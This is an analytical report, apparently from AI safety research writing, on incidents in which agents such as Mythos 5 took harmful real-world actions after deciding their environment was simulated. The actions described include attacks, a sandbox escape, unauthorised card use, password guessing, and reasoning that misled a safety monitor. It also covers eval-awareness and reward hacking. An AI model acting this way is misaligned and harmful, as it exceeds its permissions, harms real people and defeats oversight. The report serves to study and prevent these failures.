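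The alternative is that the agents would have continued whether or not they believed the target was real. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and Mythos 5 acted just as often when it wrote that its target might be real. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, some agents that the research company Trajectory Labs was testing in October 2026 recognised that they were on a copy of a website and went to the real one. This is hard to explain as a mistake about where they were.

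Neither explanation is complete, because the drive to finish a task can produce the mistaken belief. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in its run whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, that figure was close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had grown. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% and continued.

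Mythos 5 also may not have believed what it said. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tools' output gave some indication that the environment was real. The company considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

The evidence suggests that persistence was the main cause for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 also persisted, but an explicit prohibition stopped it, so its main failure was to assume that it had permission. A mistaken belief explains more of the internal model's behaviour, though that model also read the evidence selectively. During the run it judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while separate copies of it judged 66% to be.

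An agent's mistaken belief can also mislead the software that supervises it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A guardrail for web agents should therefore be able to judge an action without the agent's explanation of it.

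### How far a test in a copy can be trusted

If agents persist past obstacles regardless of where they think they are, a copy with the same obstacles can predict their behaviour on the live web. But if their behaviour depends on whether they think the consequences are real, a copy predicts it reliably only when they believe the same thing in both places. An agent that recognises the copy might behave worse there because it expects no harm, or better because it suspects a test.

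Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated and real and also set a task they could not solve within the exercise's limits. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents, and its newer models did better in them.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
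|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The last column comes from programming, data and system administration tasks that the model could not complete inside its sandbox, so the same tendency appears outside hacking exercises. But the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the tests was built to provoke misbehaviour.

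It is harder to establish that the newer models would also do better on the live web. In the hacking exercise, they took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which it was. If the targets had been real, they might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that the real internet was fake, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

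Researchers can reduce this problem by making copies more convincing. AISI simulated a programming agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in the standard version of the software the simulation was based on. AISI also ran tasks drawn from its own staff's real use of such an agent, which helps to separate suspicion caused by an odd task from suspicion caused by an unconvincing environment. However, a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

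### What simulated training teaches

Companies now train agents by trial and error on clones of well-known sites. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) describes imitations of Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. An agent trained mostly on such clones has some reason to assume that the next site it visits is also a clone. Anthropic suspects that its own models have acquired this bias, because many of their training environments are simulations.

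One training example closely resembles the flight errand. Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had no card, but it could see a colleague's. It noted in its reasoning that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then decided to go ahead because it was in a sandbox. In other tasks it guessed passwords or entered invented personal details in application forms. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest behaviour justified in this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no proper solution.

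The model was right that the sites were fake, but acting on such guesses is dangerous on the live web, even if they are usually correct. Suppose an agent pays with someone else's card whenever it is 95% sure that an airline's site is a copy. If its estimates are accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 such payments would charge a real person. The agent can avoid this risk by following the same rules in a copy as on a real site.

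If mistaken belief is the main problem, developers should penalise harmful actions in simulated training even though nobody gets hurt. They should also tell agents the truth about their environment, and confirm that it has no network connection before saying so. Better copies alone would not be enough, since an agent that cannot tell a copy from a real site might treat both as fake.

If persistence is the main problem, agents need practice at giving up. Simulations suit this well because developers can make a task impossible and reward the agent only for stopping. Anthropic had early versions of such exercises when it trained Mythos 5. It made one version of the model with the exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because its employees found it more usable. Training had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic now thinks leaving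 out the exercises was a mistake.

A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5, continued its training with a broader set of these exercises, and rated the resulting model for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 at the starting point. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so the improvement may be smaller on real sites.

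Training that rewards cheating can make an agent less safe. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged "reward hacking", or earning the reward in ways the designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. A replica that rewards forbidden shortcuts may therefore teach an agent to look for shortcuts elsewhere, including on real sites.
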